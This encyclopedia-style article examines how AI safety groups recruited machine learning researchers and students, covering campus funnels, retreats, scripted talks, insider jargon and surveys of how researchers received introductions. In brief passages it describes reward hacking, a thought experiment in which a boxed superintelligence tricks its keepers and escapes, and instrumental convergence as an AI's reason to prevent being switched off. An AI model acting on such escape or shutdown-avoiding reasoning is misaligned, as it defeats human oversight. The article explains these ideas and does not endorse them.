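# Complaints of Preaching and Moral Pressure in Recruiting Machine Learning Researchers to AI Safety

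## How AI safety groups came to recruit machine learning researchers

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of the field focuses on catastrophe, especially existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2015, people in that part of the field have tried to recruit students and faculty from machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data and underlies nearly all current AI. Some of the people they approached complained that the recruiters preached, used jargon and spent money too freely, and some felt accused of endangering the world with their work. These complaints were most common in 2022 and 2023, when AI safety was still a small field with a doubtful reputation in most computer science departments.

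### Safety research and capabilities research

Recruiters commonly divide AI research in two. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, and safety research makes them less dangerous. A team that trains a model to write longer programs is doing capabilities research; a team that tests whether the model deceives its users is doing safety research. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned what had been a philosophers' worry into tasks that a machine learning laboratory could take on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five:

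- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot check piece by piece;
- safe exploration, which is learning by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, the ability to cope with conditions unlike those in training.

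Scholars disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. A study of racial bias in mortgage software would then count as AI safety, but they point out that people in the field often do not use the term that way. Researchers who study present harms such as bias usually call their subject AI ethics, and some of them see AI safety as a rival for attention.

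The line between safety and capabilities research is just as unclear. Researchers worried about controlling AI did much to develop the technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which companies then used to turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Understanding a model's inner mechanisms can help engineers improve the model as well as inspect it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models), blur the line further by employing many safety researchers and presenting safety as part of their mission. Recruiters who urged researchers to move from capabilities to safety were therefore relying on a distinction that specialists dispute.

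### From one institute to the campuses

The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe took shape outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and wrote at length about machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent safety researchers say those writings and his Harry Potter fan fiction led them to enter the field. His readers gathered on a web forum, LessWrong, and called themselves rationalists.

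Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea into academia. In a 2003 paper he described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which destroys humanity because people and everything they need are raw material. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Two years later Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which gave the cause an advocate whom computer scientists already knew. AI safety still made slow progress within computer science. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes the support of Russell and Bostrom but describes AI safety as a "nascent research community", with workshops at the large AI conferences and no conference of its own.

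AI safety groups drew their money and organisers largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Its early members looked for the charities that saved the most lives per dollar, and often settled on mosquito nets for malarial regions. Some took highly paid jobs to give the salary away. Part of the movement turned to AI through similar calculations, in which even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by everyone alive and everyone who might live later, gives a far larger toll than malaria's. The movement also favoured neglected problems, and hardly anyone was working on the risk from AI. Critics call the claims about extinction unscientific, and the calculation does need a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

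EA and the rationalists overlapped from the start in membership and in taste. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the field's habits in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), treat the overlapping groups as a single community that shares moral convictions as well as ways of producing knowledge. Transformer reports that effective altruists make up a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they came to it so early. The largest philanthropic funder of the field, Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has close ties to the movement. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

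That foundation made AI risk a priority in 2016. According to a 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News, the plan that followed was to build a supply of young people who would take jobs at the leading companies and press for change from inside. Deliberately increasing the number of people and institutions in a research field is known as field-building. In an early example, MIRI helped to run a series of workshops for computer scientists between 2018 and 2020. In the summer of 2021, an EA group in Cambridge, England, ran a seven-week online reading course for 168 people, with a syllabus by Richard Ngo, later of OpenAI. At about the same time, students at Stanford started MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Campus groups followed, and the Anchorage Daily News counted about 20 that had appeared in the United States and Europe in the eighteen months before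 its report, many led by students with foundation money. At Harvard and MIT, one round of introductory reading groups enrolled about 130 people.

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how these recruiting methods could work together. Someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. He took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He won a small grant in 2022, paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, tells this story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). She collected such accounts from people whose work she admires, so they are deliberately success stories.

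For a broader 2023 survey, her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what the four strongest influences on their careers were. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of EA. These figures are fair evidence that recruiting worked on the people who stayed, but the survey did not reach the people it put off, so it cannot show how many there were.

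### Why recruiters wanted working researchers

The most obvious reason AI safety groups recruited machine learning researchers was a shortage of people. In early 2023 TIME magazine put the number of researchers working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, at 80 to 120 worldwide. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed that year's open letter for a pause in AI development, compares this with the thousands of engineers building more capable systems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) uses a wider count, but its estimate for 2022 is still small, at 400 full-time workers, about 300 of them technical. It counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, and an academic reader objected that this misses university researchers who do the same work under another name.

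Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, argued that the open problems needed thousands of researchers, so the discussion could not stay inside "the relatively small EA community". He thought more than a third of the machine learning research community should eventually work on safety. Established researchers also knew how to run large experiments and supervise students, skills that philosophers and forum writers lacked.

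The benefit of recruiting a machine learning researcher came almost entirely from the extra safety work. Some enthusiasts hoped that each recruit would also slow capabilities research, but with about a hundred people working on safety and several thousand on capabilities, one move enlarged the first group by one percent and shrank the second by only a few hundredths of a percent. Which of these aims a recruiter stressed affected how the approach sounded, since a person can hear "come and help with this problem" quite differently from "stop what you are doing".

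Recruiting also attracted effort because it seemed to do so much good for the time it took. Bergal sets out the usual argument that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life has almost doubled the good they do over their whole career. This assumes that the friend can be persuaded and will then do what the recruiter had in mind. A former helper at the MIRI workshops questioned the second assumption in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS. The helper's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left determined to work on it, but took a job in capabilities research at OpenAI a few months later. This is one anecdote, but the helper had no reason to invent it and offers the sensible explanation that recruiters spend a few hours with people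 whose next decades they hope to influence, and see very little of what those people do afterwards.

### What an academic career rewards

A machine learning career depends on publishing papers at a few conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and on how often those papers are cited. A doctoral student has five or six years to write a handful of them as lead author. Acceptance depends heavily on luck. In 2014, when the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Advisers matter as much as reviewers. An adviser's grants usually pay the student and so tend to determine the research topic, and an adviser's letter can decide whether the student gets the next job. A student who leaves the group's subject for one that the adviser thinks foolish therefore risks losing publications,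 funding and a good recommendation.

Around 2021, AI safety had little to offer that counted toward an academic career. Much of the field's discussion took place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and hiring committees gave no credit for posts there. David Krueger, a machine learning professor now in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences. According to Transformer, one common answer was "We don't know how to write ML papers." Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Academic standing did not carry over to the forums either. The Alignment Forum's moderators wanted to see good posts on LessWrong before admitting anyone, even someone with a job in alignment research.

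In the 1950s and 1960s, leading AI researchers promised machines that would match human beings within a generation. The machines did not appear, and governments cut funding in the 1970s. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, after companies lost faith in expert systems, which are programs built on hand-written rules. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to promise small, measurable improvements, such as fewer errors in labelling photographs, and to distrust anyone who spoke of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. People who warned that AGI might kill everyone were relying on the same forecast that had embarrassed the field twice.

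Recruiters knew that many machine learning researchers were wary of AI safety. Hendrycks and three colleagues left a full discussion of existential risk out of their 2021 survey of safety problems, which they wrote for academics, because many of those readers would not have been receptive, Hendrycks later explained. The Anchorage Daily News reported that the student who founded Stanford's AI alignment group in 2022 wrote in its launch plan that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the whole AI safety community as "very fringe". Another researcher compared the suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter.

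### The field in 2026

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made powerful AI a common topic of conversation. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton left Google that May to warn about AI. Both then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, a student who raised AI risk with an adviser could cite two of the most respected people in the field.

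Safety is now a sought-after specialty. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, called it a "super, super hot topic" and told Transformer that universities had no trouble finding students for it. The 2025 field analysis puts the workforce at about 1,100, almost three times its 2022 figure.

Admissions to MATS show the change most clearly. The programme took 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, its first with open applications, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, according to figures in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. How fast applications grew is less certain. Transformer reports a roughly twentyfold rise over three years, while Kidd's essay gives a rate of 1.8 times a year, or about sixfold over three years. The two probably start from different cohorts. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applicants and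 126 offers for the summer of 2026, an offer rate of 5.7%. The rate rose slightly because the programme was its largest yet, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, some from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. MATS added a third annual cohort that autumn.

The shortage has moved from newcomers to people who could train them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said there were many talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so organisations hired only people who needed little help. Selection has also changed as the pool of candidates has grown. For its largest track, experimental research, MATS now ranks applicants by a formula that gives 50% of the weight to research skill, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills, with no separate term for concern about catastrophe. Some veterans dislike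 the result. One complained in the discussion of Kidd's essay that half the fellows in recent cohorts could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. A fellow who had attended an early cohort and a recent one saw some truth in this but had found most of the other fellows very worried.

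## Recruiting methods that felt like religious conversion

The campus groups that multiplied in 2022 recruited students in fairly regular steps: a mailing-list invitation, free food, an introductory talk, a private conversation, a reading course, a weekend away and help finding a job. Student religious groups often recruit in much the same way, and some of the students noticed the resemblance. Theo Hawking made the fullest complaint in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), an essay about why Hawking and several friends had kept away from effective altruism (EA) at university. The essay is about EA groups, which recruited undergraduates for AI safety among other causes, so it bears only indirectly on working machine learning researchers.

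### From the mailing list to the job

In *The Tree of Life*, Gabriel Mukobi (2022) drew his plan for Stanford's new AI alignment group as a tree. The soil was a wide pool of students, the roots were a "funnel" to find the interested and able ones, the trunk was a "pipeline" of training, and the branches were a network of people already working in the field. He estimated that four organisers, each working ten hours a week, could take 64 students through reading groups and support 20 core members. The plan is good evidence of what an organiser wanted but weaker evidence of what students experienced, because Mukobi added a note in June 2023 that the group had departed significantly from parts of it.

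Mukobi wanted the invitation to reach students whom the EA club had missed, before their timetables filled up. Some students who cared about AI had heard of the club's introductory course and decided not to apply, so a separate group could approach them "without the direct EA association". The email he sent to Stanford mailing lists in September 2022 did not mention effective altruism, the Anchorage Daily News reported. A student reading it could not tell that the group had grown out of an EA club. The email described a world free of disease and poverty if AI came to share human values, and human extinction or permanent disempowerment if it did not. It also offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction.

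At Harvard and MIT the first contact was often more personal. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written in late 2022, organisers describe posting on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics courses and asking well-connected members to recommend the programme to their friends by direct message. A message that looked like a classmate's own suggestion might therefore have been sent at an organiser's request. The organisers presented AI safety first as an interesting technical problem and only then as a moral cause.

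Free food brought busy people into the room. Mukobi planned to present the main ideas to an audience "captive with free food and books for an hour", lead a short discussion and then ask everyone to sign up for a reading group. In the discussion of Hawking's essay, a former organiser in London recalled that someone in 2018 had compared their group's free books to free Bibles.

Organisers saw one-to-one conversations as a chance to answer each student's doubts and give career advice. Mukobi thought many students needed someone to press their "start" button. Hawking saw an advertisement inviting new students to book a walk with a committee member, who would talk to them about effective altruism and their careers. Hawking had known about the movement for years and was already sympathetic, but thought the group was trying too hard and was reminded of student religious societies.

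The reading course came next, and organisers used it partly to find out who would stay. Mukobi expected many students to drop out once they learned what the work involved. To keep the rest, he proposed reminders before each meeting and a shared spreadsheet where each student would write a question beside their name. Of the roughly 130 people who enrolled at Harvard and MIT, about 60 were still attending near the end of the semester. The organisers blamed a late start and a lack of office space at MIT, among other things, and thought they had taken too long to reach the technical material. Many participants liked the recent research on models' inner workings best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

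The next step was a retreat, which the Centre for Effective Altruism, a supporter of EA groups, describes as a gathering of two or more days, usually outside the city, where members connect and inspire each other. The Harvard and MIT groups held two in the autumn of 2022 for a total of 85 people, with guests from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several participants said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field. Organisers valued retreats for this effect. An organiser posting as tlevin (2022) argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* that they should be a top priority, having met people who had long accepted the arguments but changed their plans only after a weekend away.

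In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former member of Columbia's group describes flying to San Francisco for a conference and an exclusive retreat three months after joining, and feeling "totally lost" at the retreat. Tlevin withdrew most of the argument for retreats in August 2023, partly because of this essay. Rockwell (2022) worried in *Should we call them something other than retreats?* that the word suggested luxury and religion.

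By the end of the series the organisers were offering practical help. Mukobi wrote that the group would do everything it could to get its core members a useful job in AI alignment, and the Harvard and MIT organisers introduced their keenest and most skilled students to professionals. This help was valuable to students who wanted such a job but awkward for those who were undecided, because the adviser already had a preferred answer. One former EA organiser recalled that it was hard to ask students which careers interested them while also telling them which careers the research favoured.

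Most of these steps are still in use. In October 2026 MIT AI Alignment advertised an eight-week introductory course with free food, an office open to members day and night, and conversations about careers or research for anyone curious. MIT AI Alignment and its Harvard counterpart also hold weekend retreats every semester.

Professors had little role in the Stanford plan. To protect the group's reputation, Mukobi had decided to avoid "unaligned" professors, meaning those who did not think the problem worth working on, until the group was better established, perhaps through papers at the main machine learning conferences. The one exception was that organisers could ask any professor for a few minutes at the start of a class. The caution was understandable, but organisers would be asking sceptical professors for access to their students without first asking for their objections, even though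 those professors were the people at Stanford best able to tell a beginner where the argument might be wrong.

### Scripts, records and unanswered objections

Hawking objected in particular to organisers who introduced EA by reading from a script. The Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops on existential risk for students, published a transcript of a talk for organisers to use, and a support site for EA groups supplied slides with suggested wording, though both encouraged organisers to adapt the material. Scripts suited beginners, as many organisers were. One training programme required only that somebody in a new group had spent 25 hours on EA ideas, which its staff described as a minimum. But to a listener, a script can sound like someone else's words chosen to produce a result. A friend of Hawking's said he would "run far" from any group that tried to recruit him this way, even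 one with harmless beliefs.

Some organisers also kept students' details in databases like those sales teams use to track customers. They recorded, without asking, what students had told them in private conversations, and were surprised that anyone minded. Hawking suggested that organisers drop any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and check with friends outside the movement before starting a new one.

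Another friend joined an introductory course at a different university. In the first session the organisers set out the basic arguments and invited criticism, which he offered. They thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and built the following sessions on the claims he had disputed. He later used "too EA" to describe anything that appeared to offer a free choice while pushing people in one direction. A reader who had led Bible study groups recognised this from those groups, where discussion was "encouraged but never approved of". The reader sympathised with the organisers because it is hard to let people disagree while staying on topic and covering the material.

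One organiser admitted to Hawking that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. This was one person describing a temptation, and Hawking does not report that anyone found or used such moves. But the organiser was imagining a student's career as a game to win, in which the student's own judgement was only an obstacle.

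All of this comes from one writer and a handful of friends, but some organisers who replied recognised the problems. One, active in Cambridge since 2015, had shared many of the concerns for some time, and another feared they had been the sort of discussion leader who never returned to a disputed assumption. A data scientist in her thirties with machine learning experience wrote that the heavy recruitment of young students could seem "a bit predatory". People who comment on a forum post are not a random sample, so their agreement shows that the problems occurred in several places but not how common they were.

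### Counting the highly engaged

Hawking's larger argument is about whom these methods keep. EA groups were supposed to produce "highly engaged" members, people who had made the movement's aims a large part of their lives. These members are easy to count, but a civil servant who has thought seriously about the ideas and occasionally uses them is much harder to notice, and a student who leaves after one talk rarely explains why. An organiser who wants a higher count will therefore spend time on whoever seems closest to joining.

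Hawking imagines two students at an opening session. Alice has met many people with strange ideas, and she knows that undergraduates often lose debates to people repeating a professor's arguments, so she does not take losing as proof that the other side is right. She disputes an assumption, gets thanked but not answered, and loses interest. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. He hears an offer of important work among friends, and partly wants the arguments to be true. The next week, the organiser has one free hour and uses it to talk to Bob about becoming an organiser too.

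One such choice does little harm and may even be right, but Hawking worried about what happens when many groups make it every year. The Bobs become organisers, use the methods that worked on them and attract more people like themselves, while the Alices go elsewhere. A method that brings in ten enthusiasts a year, two of whom can repeat it, soon accounts for most of the movement's growth. As the movement grows this way, it has fewer people who would notice if it were mistaken.

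Hawking conceded that in AI safety, one person doing the work might be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who found the subject fairly important but would not change careers for it. But a few researchers probably do most of the good, and Hawking believed those few had unusually good judgement. A recruiter whose methods brought in more people but lost those like Alice could therefore lose the best researchers. One reader added that a newcomer who immediately sees a sensible objection to an introductory argument is the sort of person who might make progress on alignment.

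Organisers disputed the account. James, of the Global Challenges Project, agreed that groups gave most attention to people who already agreed with them but doubted that a target was the cause. He said most student groups were small and chaotic, and their leaders had coursework and lacked the time to argue with sceptics. Another reader had talked to organisers at Stanford, MIT and three other universities and found that they usually described success as good research, jobs and new projects. A third pointed out that Alice and Bob were invented, and that one could just as easily invent a sceptic who stayed and an aimless believer who left for another society.

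The third objection is fair, and the Harvard and MIT numbers cannot settle the matter because the organisers did not report whether the people who left were more sceptical than those who stayed. James's reply weakens Hawking's case less. Whether or not anyone is counting, a group will fill up with easily persuaded people if tired organisers favour those who agree with them.

### Do other societies recruit this way?

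Several readers told Hawking that the methods were ordinary. One had spent about five years in community organising, including running recruitment for a sorority, and described scripted conversations, contact databases and counts of new members as standard practice. Others said that fraternities record who comes to which events, and that a local branch of a climate campaign might use an introductory talk from its national office. The evidence is their own testimony, but they are probably right about the facts, since these practices are common and nothing in Hawking's essay contradicts them.

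The habits may still have done harm here. The sorority recruiter called the tactics "sales-y" and thought this was probably why they felt slimy. Organisers in her present group ask permission before they keep notes on a conversation, a courtesy Hawking had found lacking. She also thought EA had a harder task than most societies, since it asked people to change careers because of unusual beliefs and offered little clear return.

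A free dinner means something different when the request behind it is larger or less obvious. Sororities and orchestras ask for some of a student's evenings. Banks and consulting firms are more like AI safety groups, because they also offer free food on campus and hope students will give them whole careers. But a student at a bank's reception knows that the hosts are hiring, and nobody there suggests that human survival may depend on the student's answer.

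The founder of Yale's EA group offered some evidence that people were suspicious more because of what recruiters asked for than how they asked. In 2014, the founder worked alone, wrote the messages personally and had no connection to the wider movement, but still met many people who suspected a scam, and attributed this to asking for large donations. Another defender of the organisers accepted that generous attention made people wary because they guessed the group wanted a great deal from them, and wrote, "They're basically correct about that!" If so, better manners would have removed only part of the suspicion. Asking before keeping notes and answering objections would still have taken the organisers very little effort.

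### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is the best account of recruiters talking to researchers. Hobbhahn wrote it before he founded Apollo Research. During his master's degree and doctorate in Tübingen, Germany, he spoke about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. The number depends on what counts as a conversation, since he included short chats and audiences at talks. He also stood beside a poster inviting questions at two events, one for about 150 doctoral students in machine learning and one for about 200.

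Most of the conversations went well, and people were more open than he had expected. Many asked how they could contribute, but few of those who agreed with him changed what they worked on. He also learned from them, especially about existing academic work on making systems reliable and understanding their inner workings, some of which safety researchers had been reinventing.

Hobbhahn's listeners disliked alarm most. When he opened with extinction, they were more likely to think that he wanted attention or did not do serious research. He understood why, since he reacts the same way to unexplained claims that fertiliser or nuclear power will end civilisation. Opening with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control a system that nobody can see inside, worked better. When a reader pointed out that his own poster mentioned catastrophe, Hobbhahn replied that many conversations did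 turn to extinction, but only after half an hour on other things.

Reactions also varied with seniority. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research and might change their minds. Doctoral students could follow the technical argument, but they had usually committed to a topic and knew that leaving it might mean fewer publications. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the quickest to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn suggested this was because their standing depended on their current field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He had talked to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and warned that his sample was too small for general conclusions.

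### Explaining and convincing

In his first years, Hobbhahn tried to convince people that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it. Nearly every conversation felt like a failure, because people seldom rearrange their lives after one talk. Trying to convince people also made him a worse listener. He treated his belief as settled rather than as his best working hypothesis, so he had less patience with questions and criticism.

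Hobbhahn later adopted an approach he summed up as "Explain don't convince". He aimed to explain why some people work on AI safety, then mention a few related topics that suited the listener's own research, such as designing better rewards for someone who trained systems by reward, or studying the inner workings of neural networks for someone who built them. Doctoral students who heard only that they should drop their topic could not reasonably agree, given what they needed to publish.

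He thought explaining also gave the listener more control. He wrote that first hearing of a problem from someone bent on convincing you can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses or an attempt to sell you a fake Gucci bag. He was guessing at how people felt, and does not say that any of them made the comparison, but he does report that they responded better when he explained.

Hobbhahn had no control group, however, and he mentions several other changes that could have made the later conversations easier. While he was changing his approach, he also became a doctoral student, which may have made people trust him more, and he gained practice. Language models were improving quickly, and respected academics had begun to publish on safety. The case for explaining therefore rests mainly on his own judgement of conversations he took part in.

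James had reached a similar view after doing the kind of persuading Hawking complained about. As a new and fervent member, James had argued with people, handled it badly and been baffled when they did not agree. James now advised organisers that it was nobody's job to make someone else an EA, and that patient organisers explain rather than try to persuade, as hurried ones do. Explaining and persuading are still hard to separate. In forum replies collected as *All of james's Comments + Replies*, James describes a bounty for prepared answers to common objections. The answers could acknowledge disagreement within EA, but they were meant to defend the Global Challenges Project's view.

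One of Hawking's readers doubted that curious people mind persuasion at all. The reader thought speakers sound insincere when they describe a terrible danger and then add that nobody has to believe it or do anything about it, and preferred speakers who admit they want to persuade and give reasons. On this view, Alice's discussion leaders should have persuaded better, by answering her. Another reader agreed but still bristled when strangers started arguing, unprompted, about what was good for her.

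The objection is a good one, and it limits how much of Hobbhahn's advice is useful. A recruiter can hope to change someone's mind and still treat the person fairly, provided the recruiter is open about that hope and answers objections. Hawking's friend received only thanks, whereas the academics who challenged Hobbhahn pointed him to work he had not read and made him fix his argument. Hawking stayed interested in effective altruism because of older members who were interesting to talk to and never tried to pass on their values. Hawking eventually adopted some of their outlook, but thought this would have happened sooner without the university group.

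## Insider language and arguments that put researchers off

Much of AI safety's vocabulary came from LessWrong and effective altruism, where few machine learning researchers had spent any time. Technical terms save effort among people who share them, but someone who doesn't know a term has to interrupt and ask, or keep quiet and lose the thread. Either way, they discover that the others have been having this conversation for years. A newcomer who uses the terms correctly shows that they have read what everyone else has read, so the vocabulary can mark who belongs to the group even if nobody intends it to.

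### Four terms and how they sound

Insiders use the term "x-risk", short for existential risk, to separate extinction or permanent ruin from disasters that humanity could recover from. An outsider may hear science fiction, or a claim that present harms hardly matter. Some safety people did make that claim. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field, two of whom regretted how quickly their colleagues had dismissed worries about racism and sexism in AI.

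P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Insiders ask for it to find out quickly how worried someone is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the extremes as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. People do not always say whether their number assumes that someone will build AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives could answer either 10% or 20%. To a researcher who estimates probabilities from data, the notation can look like false precision, and "doom" can sound like a joke or a prophecy.

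Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals whatever their main goals are. For example, a system meant to cut a warehouse's costs and one meant to cure a disease both have a reason to prevent people from switching them off, because neither can achieve its goal once it is off. Insiders use the phrase as shorthand for this argument about why a machine might be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be hostile. Machine learning researchers already use "convergence" for the point at which training settles down, so they may misunderstand the phrase.

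Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and insiders plan their careers around them. David Krueger, the machine learning professor, found that "short timelines" were among the main reasons newcomers gave him for choosing a company over a university, since a doctorate takes years. An academic who remembers the failed predictions of earlier decades may feel that a question about their timelines assumes such AI is coming, which they doubt. Even insiders can misunderstand each other's use of the term, because Field uses "desired timelines" for when people want AGI rather than when they expect it.

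### Arguments about imagined machines

The arguments could be as unfamiliar as the words. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger retold a story he associated with LessWrong. In it, people shut a superintelligent machine away and let it answer one yes-or-no question a day. The machine works out what the outside world is like from tiny rounding errors in its own hardware, then tricks everyone and escapes. Because nobody knows how intelligent such a machine would be, the teller assumes it is intelligent enough to do all this.

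Krueger said many people objected to this assumption, and his own intuition was against it too. He was unsure how many people really believed the story. But he thought the disagreement mattered for safety, and he wanted researchers to test how much a system could infer about the world from very limited data.

Nine of McLean's experts thought the movement had relied too much on abstract theory, the most common complaint in the interviews. One of them, Alex Turner, criticised the "conjunctive burden" of long arguments, which hold only if every step is right. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work because researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A reader of the interviews replied that some experiments could have started sooner,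 such as attacks on the strong Go-playing programs available from about 2017.

Field quotes the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, who described two approaches to AI safety. In the engineering approach, people look at problems that existing systems already have, including small ones that may get worse. In the philosophy approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. The best-known arguments for AI risk came from the philosophy approach, but most of the researchers whom recruiters hoped to reach had trained in the engineering approach.

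### How researchers rated eight introductions

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. They randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight fairly short essays and talks. For each one, the researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked it (from "I hated it" to "I loved it"), how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into an order of preference:

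1. *More Is Different for AI*, by Steinhardt
2. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk by Gates
3. *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, an essay by Sam Bowman, who studies language models
4. *Frequent Arguments About Alignment*, by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
5. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell
6. *Current Work in AI Alignment*, a talk by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI
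7. *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy
8. *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy

Pieces by Gates and Bowman ranked about equally, as did those by Schulman and Russell. The bottom three were pieces that effective altruists tended to like and that Gates and Burns thought were great. In written comments, researchers repeatedly asked to hear from people who worked on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

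The sample was too small to distinguish reliably between pieces with similar ratings. Gates and Burns also set the order in which everyone went through all eight, so an early piece could have affected the ratings of later ones. The organisers were sympathetic to AI safety and chose the material. They included Gates's own talk, which came second, and some researchers may have been polite about it.

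The pieces also differed in several ways. Carlsmith is a philosopher, argues abstractly and focuses on existential risk, so his low rating could reflect any of these. Christiano's sixth place suggests that a technical background was not enough to win readers over. The results fit Hobbhahn's advice to open with technical problems, but they do not show that the popular pieces would recruit anyone. One reader of the study worried that gentler introductions might lead people to work on topics less relevant to extinction, and wished the organisers had asked how much each piece changed researchers' views of the risk.

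### Does unfamiliarity explain doubt?

Field tested a related idea, that experts doubt the danger because they do not know the research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale. The table shows how many gave one of the two lowest ratings, meaning they had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it.

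| Concept | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more able than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
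| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting categories | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the least error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Everyone was familiar with the eighth concept, machine learning algorithms. Of the academics, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, although Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Not knowing a specialist term was also fairly normal, since 44% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, which Field took from Stanford's machine learning courses.

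People more familiar with the safety term "instrumental convergence" were somewhat less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). Familiarity with the term accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in answers about overstated risks and about 9% in answers about the off switch. Familiarity with the alignment problem had almost no relationship with either belief.

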